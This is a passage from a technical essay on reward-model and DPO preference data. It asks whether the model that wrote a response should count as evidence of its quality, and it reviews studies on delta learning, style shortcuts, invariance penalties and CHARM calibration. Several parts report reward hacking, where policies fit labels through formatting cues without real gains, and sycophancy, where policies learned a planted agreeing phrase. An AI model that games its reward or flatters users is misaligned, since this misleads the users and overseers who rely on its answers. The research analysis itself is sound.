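Model identity contributes most in every column, and it remained important when the researchers repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. Performance also dropped when one model had written both responses, even on pairs from the training data. Used alone, however, identity explains 27% of the variation in performance on seen pairs, compared with 36% for the strength of the participant's preference. The corresponding figures are 12% and 30% for performance on held-out pairs, and 2% and 21% for memorisation. Identity therefore seems to matter mainly in combination with other features.

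Verhoeven and colleagues class model identity as a dataset artifact that is not causally related to human preference and provides "little information about human preference at large". Their results make this doubtful. The reward models ranked the 21 sources much as the participants did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.85. Source also affects preference through the text that participants read. If better models win more often because they write better answers, a reward model that measured quality perfectly would reproduce much of the same ranking.

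The pattern of errors also doesn't show whether the reward models relied on style or on quality. They had to memorise the pairs in which a usually preferred model lost. A reward model that used only the average strength of each source would have to do the same. In the engineer's data, it would correctly predict the strong model's 760 wins but get its 240 losses wrong. But a reward model that used real, imperfect signs of quality would also favour the strong model and miss many of its losses. The errors show only that the reward models often fail to detect why a particular answer beat one from a better model.

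Verhoeven and colleagues describe their reward model (RM) results as associations and write that "these are not causal estimates of the RMs inner mechanisms." They say that finding the causes would require controlled edits to a reward model's internal representations.

The phrase "at large" is easier to defend. Since PRISM and Chatbot Arena rank the same sources differently, a reward model that has learned PRISM's ranking may be wrong elsewhere. This is a good reason to test reward models on responses from models absent from training, as Verhoeven and colleagues recommend, but a weaker reason to remove the source gap.

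### What a fixed pair of models teaches

Shortcuts are a greater danger when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Developers who build data this way rely on the delta learning hypothesis, the idea that a known difference in quality between two models can replace a judge. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) calculated how well an irrelevant feature predicts the labels in such data.

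Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as headings. Let p_c be the share of the chosen model's responses that have it and p_r the share of the rejected model's responses. Now guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both or neither have it. The guess is right whenever only the chosen response has the feature and in half of the ties:

accuracy = p_c(1 − p_r) + 1/2 [p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = 1/2 + 1/2 (p_c − p_r)

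If the rejected model uses the feature more, the opposite guess works better, so the general formula is

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the strong model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the weak model in 20%. Only the chosen response has headings in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs. Both have them in 14% and neither does in 24%, and guessing at random on these ties gets half of them right, or 19% of all pairs. Headings alone therefore predict the label 75% of the time, and more data from the same two models won't lower this figure. Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write independently, but the formula holds without this assumption, because the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one does, always equals p_c − p_r.

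The formula applies to desirable features too. If the strong model is correct 80% of the time and the weak model 50%, correctness predicts the label only 65% of the time. In this dataset, headings predict the label better than correctness does, and they are easier for a language model to detect and imitate. This is the strongest theoretical argument against keeping all of the source gap in fixed-pair data.

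A feature can be a strong shortcut even if the two models use it equally often overall. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and half about programming. The strong model puts a box around its final answer in 90% of mathematics responses and 10% of programming responses, while the weak model does the reverse. Boxes don't predict the label across the whole dataset, but they predict it 90% of the time within each subject. A language model can recognise the subject and learn a separate rule for each, so checking a feature's overall frequency isn't enough to rule out a shortcut.

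To test whether fixed model pairs harm training, Curci and colleagues took an existing DPO dataset in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judge ranked them. They kept the prompts but generated new responses with five fixed pairs from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen. They then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the small model for which the original dataset was designed. Its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points with the original data. With the fixed pairs, it fell by an average of 0.14 points across the five pairs, with individual changes ranging from −0.88 to +0.67.

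The policies fitted the fixed-pair data better even though they gained less from it. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which DPO's implied reward ranks the chosen response higher, was about 27 points higher on the fixed-pair data. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, since the policies learned to separate the pairs without improving on the benchmarks. The gap could have other causes. The fixed-pair labels always follow the same rule, whereas a judge makes mistakes, and a 32-billion-parameter model may beat a 0.6-billion-parameter one by more than the typical margin in the original data. Either difference would make the fixed pairs easier to fit.

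Length was an obvious cue in some pairs. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the pairs comparing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-0.6B and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. In the OLMo pairs, the chosen response was longer slightly less than half the time, but training OLMo2-1B-SFT on those pairs also worked poorly.

The researchers therefore described the formatting of answers to school mathematics problems with 11 features, such as bold text, boxed answers and numbered lists. For each of two model pairs, they trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses using these features. The classifier reached an AUROC of 83% for an OLMo pair and 100% for a second pair, which they selected to show how extreme the problem can be. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so 100% means that formatting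 alone separated the two models completely.

These results show that a shortcut was available, at least in mathematics. They don't prove that it caused the poor benchmark scores, because Curci and colleagues didn't control the style features directly, which they considered impractical in such a varied dataset. Instead they increased the number of generators. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark performance, drew the two responses for each prompt from different tiers, and labelled the one from the higher tier as chosen. The table shows the change in average score on seven benchmarks, in points.

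| Trained model | Many sources with a judge | Fixed pairs, average | Nine sources, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Using more generators helped three of the four models, but closed at most about two fifths of the gap with the original data. Source still determines every label in the nine-source data because the higher tier always wins, so the added diversity only makes each style marker less reliable. The judge in the original data could prefer a weaker model's answer when it was better, which may explain much of the remaining gap. If so, the fixed pairs did worse partly because their labels contained no information about individual responses, and removing source from the reward would not supply it.

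### When stronger models really do write differently

Curci and colleagues also derived what happens when the chosen and rejected models vary from pair to pair. The accuracy of a feature is then

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 |average of (p_c − p_r) over all pairs|

If a judge considers only quality, and a feature such as headings is uncorrelated with quality across the pool of models, then differences in how often models use the feature don't help predict which answer wins. Suppose two equally good models each win half of their comparisons, and one uses headings in 70% of its answers while the other uses them in 20%. Winning answers have headings as often as losing ones, so a guess based on headings is right only half the time.

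The engineer's models aren't equally good. If the strong model is the one that uses more headings and it wins 76% of the time on quality alone, 58% of chosen responses have headings and 32% of rejected ones do. Headings then predict the label 63% of the time, which is less than the 75% for a fixed pair. The judge hasn't favoured headings; they predict the label only because the better model uses them more often.

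Curci and colleagues leave this case open. They note that pooling does not remove the correlation if, for example, stronger models tend to write longer answers, and that a larger pool would not obviously help. They describe the correlation as a property of the models rather than an artifact of sampling. How a developer should handle it depends on whether the feature helps the reader. Extra length may be padding, or it may be reasoning steps that make an answer easier to check. The proof begins by sorting features into those the policy should learn and those it should ignore, so a developer can't use it to decide where length belongs.

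The same reasoning shows why the requirement can't apply to source itself. Curci and colleagues want every irrelevant feature to have an accuracy of 50%. The feature "the strong model wrote this" has an accuracy of 76% in the engineer's data. Lowering it to 50% would mean relabelling or discarding pairs until the strong model won only half of its comparisons. Their theorem supports making headings unpredictive, but it supports doing the same to source only if the models are equally good.

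### Preferences that come from the reward model's base

Some source preferences do not depend on response quality. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour text from the language model they were built on. They had reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model, or from a close relative, higher than the other groups did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

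Every group ranked the same responses, so a difference between the groups can't come from the responses being better or worse. However, the comparison measures only relative preference. If Llama-based reward models rank Llama's answers higher than Qwen-based ones do, the Llama-based models may overrate those answers or the Qwen-based models may underrate them. An engineer could reduce this bias by averaging the rankings of reward models with different bases. Unlike subtracting source means, averaging would preserve any difference in quality on which the models agree.

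Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, suggest that such preferences may come from the pretrained model on which a reward model is built. They had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models based on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", relatively high, while those based on Gemma ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", relatively high. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among their ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

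Before any reward training, the language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words. Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. During training on about 77,000 preferences, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through. With another dataset, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. Two existing reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

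This experiment shows that a reward model retains some of its base model's biases about what a good answer contains. It doesn't measure a preference for particular authors, because a one-word answer has hardly any source signature. If a base model's own responses fit those biases, they may receive higher scores, which would explain the pattern in RewardBench 2. Removing source cues from the training pairs would not fix a bias that is present before reward training starts. A developer would have to change the base model, combine several, or train on more preference data.

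Shared ancestry between the reward model and the policy also has benefits. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, whose average benchmark score was 54.1 before training. Nine well-performing reward models from the Tulu family, with training prompts similar to the policy's, raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached only 54.5 to 56.4, even though they scored higher on RewardBench 2 and were better at picking the best of 16 responses. The reason is unclear from the experiment, but a developer who avoids related models to reduce favouritism may end up with a worse policy.

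### Same-source pairs, diverse generators and held-out sources

A developer who accepts the argument against shortcuts has several remedies, most of which don't make rewards independent of source. One is to train only on pairs in which the same model wrote both responses. This is a form of source adjustment, so the strong model can still get a higher average score if its answers have more of the features that win within such pairs. However, the reward model gets no comparisons between models, and it can still learn raters' preference for length.

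In the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, Malik and colleagues took all four candidate responses to each prompt from one model. A response can follow the instruction but be poor otherwise, and using one model kept general quality similar. They also tried this in the part that tests factual accuracy. Sets from one model were not clearly harder than mixed sets, and reward models' scores on the different kinds of set had correlations above 0.85. If the reward models had relied heavily on source to judge accuracy, the single-model sets should have been noticeably harder.

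*More is Less* (2025) also supports using same-source pairs, in this case for safety training with DPO. It compares pairs that combine responses from GPT-4o and the model being trained with pairs in which the trained model wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them. The multi-model pairs gave worse safety results. The chosen and rejected responses were harder for a linear classifier to separate in the self-written pairs, as one would expect with fewer source cues. Moderate separability worked best, though, because very similar responses gave the model too little to learn from.

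Reward models can learn shortcuts from how a dataset was assembled, even when every response comes from the same source. In the Community Alignment data, where Llama wrote all the responses, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorised the choices of participants with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these participants came from a second recruitment wave.

Using diverse generators weakens the link between particular style features and the label without adjusting for source or removing source information, so better models can still win more often. The nine-source experiment suggests that this helps somewhat, but *More is Less* suggests that adding a second model can hurt if its responses always have the same label. Diversity is therefore more useful when each model supplies both chosen and rejected responses, as labeled by a judge.

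Holding out sources tests the reward model without changing the reward. The engineer trains on some models' responses and tests on those of others, so a drop in accuracy can reveal that the reward model relied on signatures of the models it was trained on. But a reward model that mistakes headings for quality may still pass if the strong held-out models also use headings.

### Invariance penalties

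Training penalties come closest to removing source directly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the approach of Veitch and colleagues to reward models, grouping responses by an unwanted factor Z, such as length:

loss = −average of log P(chosen beats rejected) + λ × sum of MMD(group m, group m′)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two groups' reward distributions, and the sum covers all pairs of groups. A larger λ brings the distributions closer together, with a greater loss of accuracy on the preference data. In the unconditional version, the groups include all responses. The conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones.

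Wang and colleagues did not use source as Z. If they had, the unconditional penalty would amount to source removal, since it would push the strong and weak models towards the same average reward. The conditional penalty would remove less. Suppose every chosen response scores 1 and every rejected response scores 0, whichever model wrote it. The conditional penalty is then zero, but the strong model averages 0.76 and the weak model 0.24, so most of the information about which model is better survives. The conditional penalty would probably still remove some real quality signal, because the strong model's chosen responses are likely to be better on average than the weak model's. With a fixed pair, all the chosen responses come from one model, so the conditional penalty has no second group to compare and does nothing.

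The researchers tested both versions of the penalty on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts. They put the phrase "Yes, you are right" at the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and of the rejected response in the other 20%, then trained a policy on the resulting reward. The policy used the phrase consistently on 92.67% of test prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The phrase and the label were strongly correlated in these data, so the unconditional penalty also discouraged learning the label. The same problem would arise if Z were source and one model usually won.

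In a film-review task where the researchers created a false link between certain topics and positive reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias most but lowered average accuracy from about 74% to between 58% and 61%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to about 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions greatly improved accuracy. No version was best in every case, so an engineer needs to measure accuracy as well as bias to choose between them.

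In all of these tests, the researchers knew that Z should not affect the reward, because they had planted the correlation or because Z was something like a person's race. They acknowledge that their method depends on such a judgment, and in a footnote they define "true" causality as "the user's belief about what is true". Researchers can't make such a simple judgment about source, because it affects both irrelevant habits and accuracy, and the penalty can't separate the two.

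*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to make the separation automatically by dividing a reward model's internal representation into a causal part, which predicts preferences, and a non-causal part. Adversarial training strips the non-causal part of information that predicts reward, while a reconstruction task makes the two parts together retain the content of the response. On mixed-source data, this would not necessarily remove source information. If recognising the strong model helps predict preferences, the training objective favours keeping that information in the part labelled causal.

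## The case for treating source as evidence of quality

Removing source information also discards evidence about which labels are wrong. The engineer's raters preferred the weak model's answer on 240 of 1,000 prompts, and some of those votes were probably mistakes. A rater may have misread the question or missed an error. Because the strong model usually writes the better answer, a vote for its answer is more likely to be right than a vote for the weak model's.

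Preference labels can be noisy enough for a response's source to be useful evidence of its quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators on only about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If a single judgment of two responses is that unreliable, knowing that one came from a much better model may be stronger evidence of which is better than the judgment itself.

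### How far source should shift belief

Let p be the share of prompts on which the strong model's answer really is better, and let a be the chance that a vote picks the better answer. After a vote for the weak model's answer, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the strong answer is better = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a

The engineer can work out p from the vote share for any assumed a, because 0.76 = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a). If votes are right 80% of the time, p is 93%, which is higher than the observed 76% because random mistakes pull the vote share towards 50%. The odds that the strong answer is better are then 14 to 1 before the vote. A vote for the weak answer divides them by 4, to 3.5 to 1, so the strong answer still has a 78% chance of being better.

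| Accuracy of a vote | Strong answer really better | Chance that a vote for the weak answer is wrong, ignoring source | The same chance, using source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 20% | 78% |
| 90% | 83% | 10% | 34% |
| 95% | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| 99% | 77% | 1% | 3% |
| 100% | 76% | 0% | 0% |

If votes are less than about 86% accurate, the strong answer is probably better even when the rater chose the other one. Source matters less when the same prompt has more votes. At 80% accuracy, three independent votes for the weak answer leave an 18% chance that the strong one is better.

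The same logic applies to scores. Suppose the quality of a model's responses varies around that model's average with variance τ², and a measurement of one response has an error with variance σ². If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the response's quality is a weighted average of the measurement and the model's average, in which the model's average has weight

w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

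In the earlier worked example, model A's responses were 0.8 better than B's on average. If both variances are 1, then w is 0.5, and a response from A and one from B with the same measured quality should get estimates 0.4 apart. Averaging four independent measurements cuts σ² to 0.25 and the difference to 0.16. With a perfect measurement, w is zero, because source only helps predict quality and the engineer already knows it exactly.

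Using source in this way minimises the average error but underrates unusually good answers from the weak model. Of two equally good responses, A's gets an estimate 0.8w higher on average, so the estimate is not independent of source given quality. The calculation also assumes that raters' mistakes are unrelated to source. If raters chose the strong model partly for its headings, the 76% overstates its advantage, and the engineer would be changing correct labels because of the raters' bias towards headings.

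### Labelling pairs without a judge

Geng and colleagues go further and label every pair by source alone. They pair responses from two models in the same family and always mark the larger model's response as chosen.

Under their delta learning hypothesis, a model can learn from such pairs even if both responses are poor. The hypothesis is that for some natural preference pairs, preference training improves the model beyond the level of the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the model can already write. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, which means training the model to imitate it, would do harm or at best not help. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the chosen response and the worse, rejected one.

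Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each example is a list of d random numbers, and a model is a vector θ of d weights that answers yes or no according to the sign of the weighted sum. The right answers come from an unknown vector θ*. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*, whose cosine is α. Two teacher models label every example, and training pushes a student towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

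v = θ_c/|θ_c| − θ_r/|θ_r|

where c is the better teacher and r the worse one. The part of v that points towards θ* has length α_c − α_r, which is positive however inaccurate both teachers are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors, and it does harm when it points the same way as the student's own errors. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × (overlap between the student's errors and the errors in v)

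where α_0 is the student's cosine. Random directions in a space with many dimensions hardly overlap, so the condition usually holds. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs satisfy it when d exceeds 2,000.

This supports labelling by source because many labels can be wrong as long as the chosen teacher is right more often overall. However, the proof that most pairs work relies on the teachers' errors being drawn at random. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a student may well share its teachers' errors.

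### Results for Tülu and Olmo 3

The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had learned to imitate good responses but had not had preference training. In the original Tülu 3 recipe, many models generate the responses, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o scores them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses and the judge with pairs of small models. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

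| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | Several models | 63.0 |

The last two rows differ in both responses and labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the size rule's 63.4. GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA, 62.4 to 57.7. Either GPT-4o was wrong about many of the disputed pairs, or DPO can tolerate a wrong label in one pair out of five. The benchmark scores don't settle which explanation is right, but both weaken the case for paying a judge.

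The Allen Institute for AI used the method at a larger scale for Olmo 3, with chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), a judge needs a diverse pool of models to compare, and few open models that write out long reasoning were available. Training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, although Qwen 3 32B itself scored 83.2. Training on the pairs instead raised the score to 72.9. Later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers ended at 74.1 with the preference stage and 71.9 without it, in a single run of each.

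For the chat version, the developers compared the size rule with labels from a GPT judge.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Pool of models, ranked by the judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Size rule only | 57.6 |
| Size rule and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

The judged data improved when the developers made sure the pool included weak models, so even this method benefited from knowing the sources. Its best version nearly matched the size rule, but the two had different strengths. On a mathematics benchmark, the size rule scored 79.1 and the judged pairs scored 72.6. On a test of following precise instructions, the size rule scored 78.6, below both the judged pairs (82.3) and the untrained model (83.2). Combining the two sets of data gave 80.0 in mathematics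 and 83.0 in instruction following. This is what one would expect if source and the judge make different mistakes, although the mixture may also have helped by adding responses from more models.

### A wider gap or a better chosen response

These gains could come from the gap between the two models or from the quality of the chosen responses alone. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, varied the gap while training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. They distinguish two kinds of delta. The generator-level delta is the difference in ability between the models that write the two responses, and the sample-level delta is the difference in quality between the responses in one pair. A language model judge rated the sample-level delta on five dimensions, including step coherence, or whether each reasoning step follows from the one before.

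In this experiment, the rejected responses always came from the small model s1-3B, while the chosen ones came from increasingly strong models, from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B. The average gap in step coherence between the two grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale. Scores on mathematics barely changed, perhaps because Nemotron-8B was already good at it, but scores on science and programming rose steadily. Since the rejected model never changed, a wider gap always came with better chosen responses, so we can't tell whether the gap or the better responses helped.

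Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, separated the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. They trained the same Tülu model that Geng and colleagues used, on responses that a reward model had scored. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge compares answers and scores are corrected for length. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

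Using 21 pairings of Qwen models, Geng and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Tülu's average score rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Using chosen responses better than Tülu's own added little. The two studies may be compatible, because even the narrow gaps in the experiments by Pan and colleagues may have been wide enough to reach this plateau. The benchmark also matters, since better chosen responses added only 0.7 to 2.8 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Because a reward model measured quality, a high quality score may partly reflect that model's bias toward certain sources.

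Source is useful for labelling pairs if the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters most, and for deciding which models should write the chosen responses if the quality of those responses matters most. Both uses depend on knowing which model is better, so the disagreement affects how to use source more than whether to use it.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues makes benchmark gains weaker evidence that the labels are right. Using only responses from Nemotron-4B, they built four sets of preference pairs, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers. All four sets improved Nemotron-8B's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the set in which wrong answers were chosen over right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Part of the gain may also not depend on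 the labels, and a comparison with randomly labelled pairs would help to measure how much.

Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses over those of a 3B model from the same family, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2 instead. These differences are small, but they show some benefit from labelling the stronger source as chosen.

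### Single prompts and different domains

A model's average quality is a limited guide to its response on any one prompt. GPT-4o preferred the smaller Qwen model's response in nearly a fifth of the pairs, and the size rule gives all of these the opposite label. The rule also gives the same label to a pair in which the larger model's answer is far better and a pair in which the two are almost equal. Lee and colleagues found that the 5,000 pairs with the largest judged quality differences trained Nemotron-8B about as well as all 16,500, which suggests that many source-labelled pairs add little. Defenders can accept this, because better evidence about individual responses also outweighs source in the Bayesian calculation. They argue that source is useful when such evidence is missing or too expensive.

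A higher average also isn't enough when both models are much better than the one being trained. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 72B's responses over those of Qwen 32B or 14B left it worse than before. The probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell, and Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu was learning to avoid both the good answers and the slightly better ones.

Rankings can also reverse from one domain to another. Qwen 2.5 3B beats the 1.5B model on average, but it is easier to jailbreak (get to ignore its safety training). It scored 57.6 on three tests of jailbreak resistance, compared with 71.1 for the smaller model. After training on pairs that always favoured the 3B model, Tülu's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the reversed ranking caused this drop. It can't be the whole explanation, because Tülu's resistance also fell to 82.0 with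 the Llama pair, even though the larger Llama model was more resistant, and to 79.1 with the original judged data.

The engineer could rank the sources separately in each domain, using the strong model's advantage on mathematics to label mathematics pairs and ignoring source where the two models are equally good. This requires a benchmark for each domain, and model size alone is a poor substitute when comparing models from different families. Curci and colleagues point out that Gemma 2 2B outperforms Qwen1.5-4B despite having half as many parameters.

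### Style and quality under a source rule

The most serious objection is that a labelling rule based on source makes style and quality inseparable in the data. A theorem by Pan and colleagues describes what DPO learns if training reaches the lowest possible loss. For a given prompt, let P_w(y) be the probability of response y among the chosen responses, and P_l(y) its probability among the rejected ones. If the two responses are drawn independently, the implied reward is

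reward of y = log(P_w(y) / P_l(y)) + a constant

When the strong model writes every chosen response and the weak model every rejected one, P_w and P_l are the two models' probabilities. The ratio then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to have written y. If trained to convergence, the policy would be rewarded for any trait that makes its responses more like the strong model's and less like the weak model's.

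In the earlier example of a fixed pair, the strong model used headings in 70% of its answers and was correct in 80%, while the weak model used headings in 20% and was correct in 50%. If the two features are independent, adding headings raises the implied reward by log(0.7/0.2) − log(0.3/0.8), or 2.2. Making a wrong answer correct raises it by log(0.8/0.5) − log(0.2/0.5), or 1.4. A wrong answer with headings would therefore receive a higher implied reward than a correct one without them.

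Geng and colleagues showed that preference training can greatly amplify a small difference in style. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response, to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. Its average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Training it to imitate the three-heading responses instead lowered the average to 4.4. The experiment supports the delta learning hypothesis, since the model went far beyond its training examples, but it also shows that DPO exaggerates an irrelevant difference as readily as a useful one. Less visible habits may also spread. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up the habit of agreeing with users from neutral preference data, and its experiments include pairs of Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B.

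Defenders have evidence that style doesn't explain all of the benefit. In the most successful Qwen data, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones 777, so Tülu could not have gained just by learning to write more. Tülu's score on a test of competition mathematics rose from 31.2 to 42.6, and headings alone are unlikely to explain that. Geng and colleagues read the pairs and found that in some, only the larger model was correct. In others, it gave more detail, or wrote out its reasoning while the smaller model gave just an answer. Writing out reasoning is a difference in style, but it can also make answers more accurate, so a correction that removed it could remove real quality.

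Developers can also weaken the link between source and style while still using source as evidence. The Olmo 3 developers found that the larger Qwen model tended to write longer responses, so for chat they kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They also added the judged pairs, in which source doesn't determine the label. Using more generators without a judge appears to be a weaker remedy, since in experiments by Curci and colleagues it recovered only part of what fixed pairs lost.

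The engineer can further limit the role of source by using it only to interpret uncertain votes. If votes are 80% accurate, a single vote for the weak model's answer would be weak evidence, but three independent votes would outweigh the strong model's record. A reliable check of the answer would make source irrelevant.

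## The case for removing only the excess over human ratings

The engineer's raters preferred the strong model's answers 76% of the time, but the reward model's scores give them an 88% win rate. A middle position is to keep the gap in the raters' preferences and remove only what the reward model adds. On the Bradley-Terry scale, 88% corresponds to a gap of 1.99 and 76% to a gap of 1.15. Subtracting the difference, 0.84, from the score of each of the strong model's responses would lower their win rate to about 76%, matching the raters.

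Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that if people and a language model judge both value a feature, removing its effect from the judge's scores moves those scores further from human ratings. They compared six judges with human votes on Chatbot Arena and found that all six gave less credit for length than the voters did, and more for bold text. Penalising length on the assumption that judges overvalue it would have increased their disagreement with the voters.

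### How CHARM fits an offset

Zhu and colleagues turned the idea into a method, CHARM, which uses Chatbot Arena ratings as the human standard. It first compares each model's average reward with its Elo rating to find models that score too high. Their main example, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, has a rating of 1216, below GPT-4o-mini's 1273. Yet its length-controlled win rate under AlpacaEval's language model judge was 72.4%, against 50.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

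There are probably other models like this one. When Zhu and colleagues scored the answers of all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection, small models tuned on preference data ranked unusually high. Princeton NLP's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* reports that preference tuning raised the original Gemma model's AlpacaEval win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge moved by less than a point. The high rankings may arise because tuning teaches models to write answers that automated judges score highly, although it could also have made the answers more helpful in ways that neither the mathematics nor the knowledge test measures.

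The next step is to have the over-valued model and a reference model, here GPT-4o-mini, answer the same 20,000 prompts. The Elo formula gives the share of comparisons that the over-valued model should win:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((1273 − 1216)/400)) = 0.419

The reward model's own estimate is the average of σ(s_O − s_R) over the prompts, where s_O and s_R are its scores for the over-valued and reference models' answers and σ converts a Bradley-Terry score difference into a probability. For Skywork, one of the five reward models tested, the reported mismatch implies an estimate of about 79%. CHARM then finds the offset Δ that brings the average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) as close as possible to 41.9%.

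If the over-valued model led by the same margin on every prompt, the offset Δ would be −1.65, because a 79% win rate corresponds to a margin of 1.32 and a 41.9% win rate to one of −0.33. Real margins vary, so the necessary offset is larger in magnitude. For example, if the margins on three prompts are 5, 2 and 0, the win probabilities are 0.99, 0.88 and 0.50, which average 0.79. An offset of −2.83 changes them to 0.90, 0.30 and 0.06, which average 0.42.

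CHARM uses the adjusted scores to relabel the pairs, marking whichever response now scores higher as chosen. In the three-prompt example, the over-valued model's response is still chosen on the first prompt but is rejected on the other two. The reward model then trains on the new labels for one pass, and the offset is not used again. The retrained reward model takes only text as input, so it has to learn which features of a response to score lower.

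The relabelling can overshoot because the offset matches probabilities, while the labels are all-or-nothing. If all margins were identical, an offset of −1.65 would leave each at −0.33, and the reference model would win every pair instead of the intended 58%. The overshoot is smaller when margins vary. If they were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the over-valued model would win about 35% of the labels instead of the intended 42%.

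To measure how far a reward model departs from the ratings, Zhu and colleagues define the Mismatch Degree. With P̂ as the reward model's estimate and P as the Elo-derived win rate,

Mismatch Degree = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

The denominator is the largest possible error, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. Skywork's Mismatch Degree fell from 0.639 before calibration to 0.03 afterwards, so the retrained model's win rate is within about two points of the target. For the engineer's reward model, the Mismatch Degree would be 0.12/0.76, or about 0.16.

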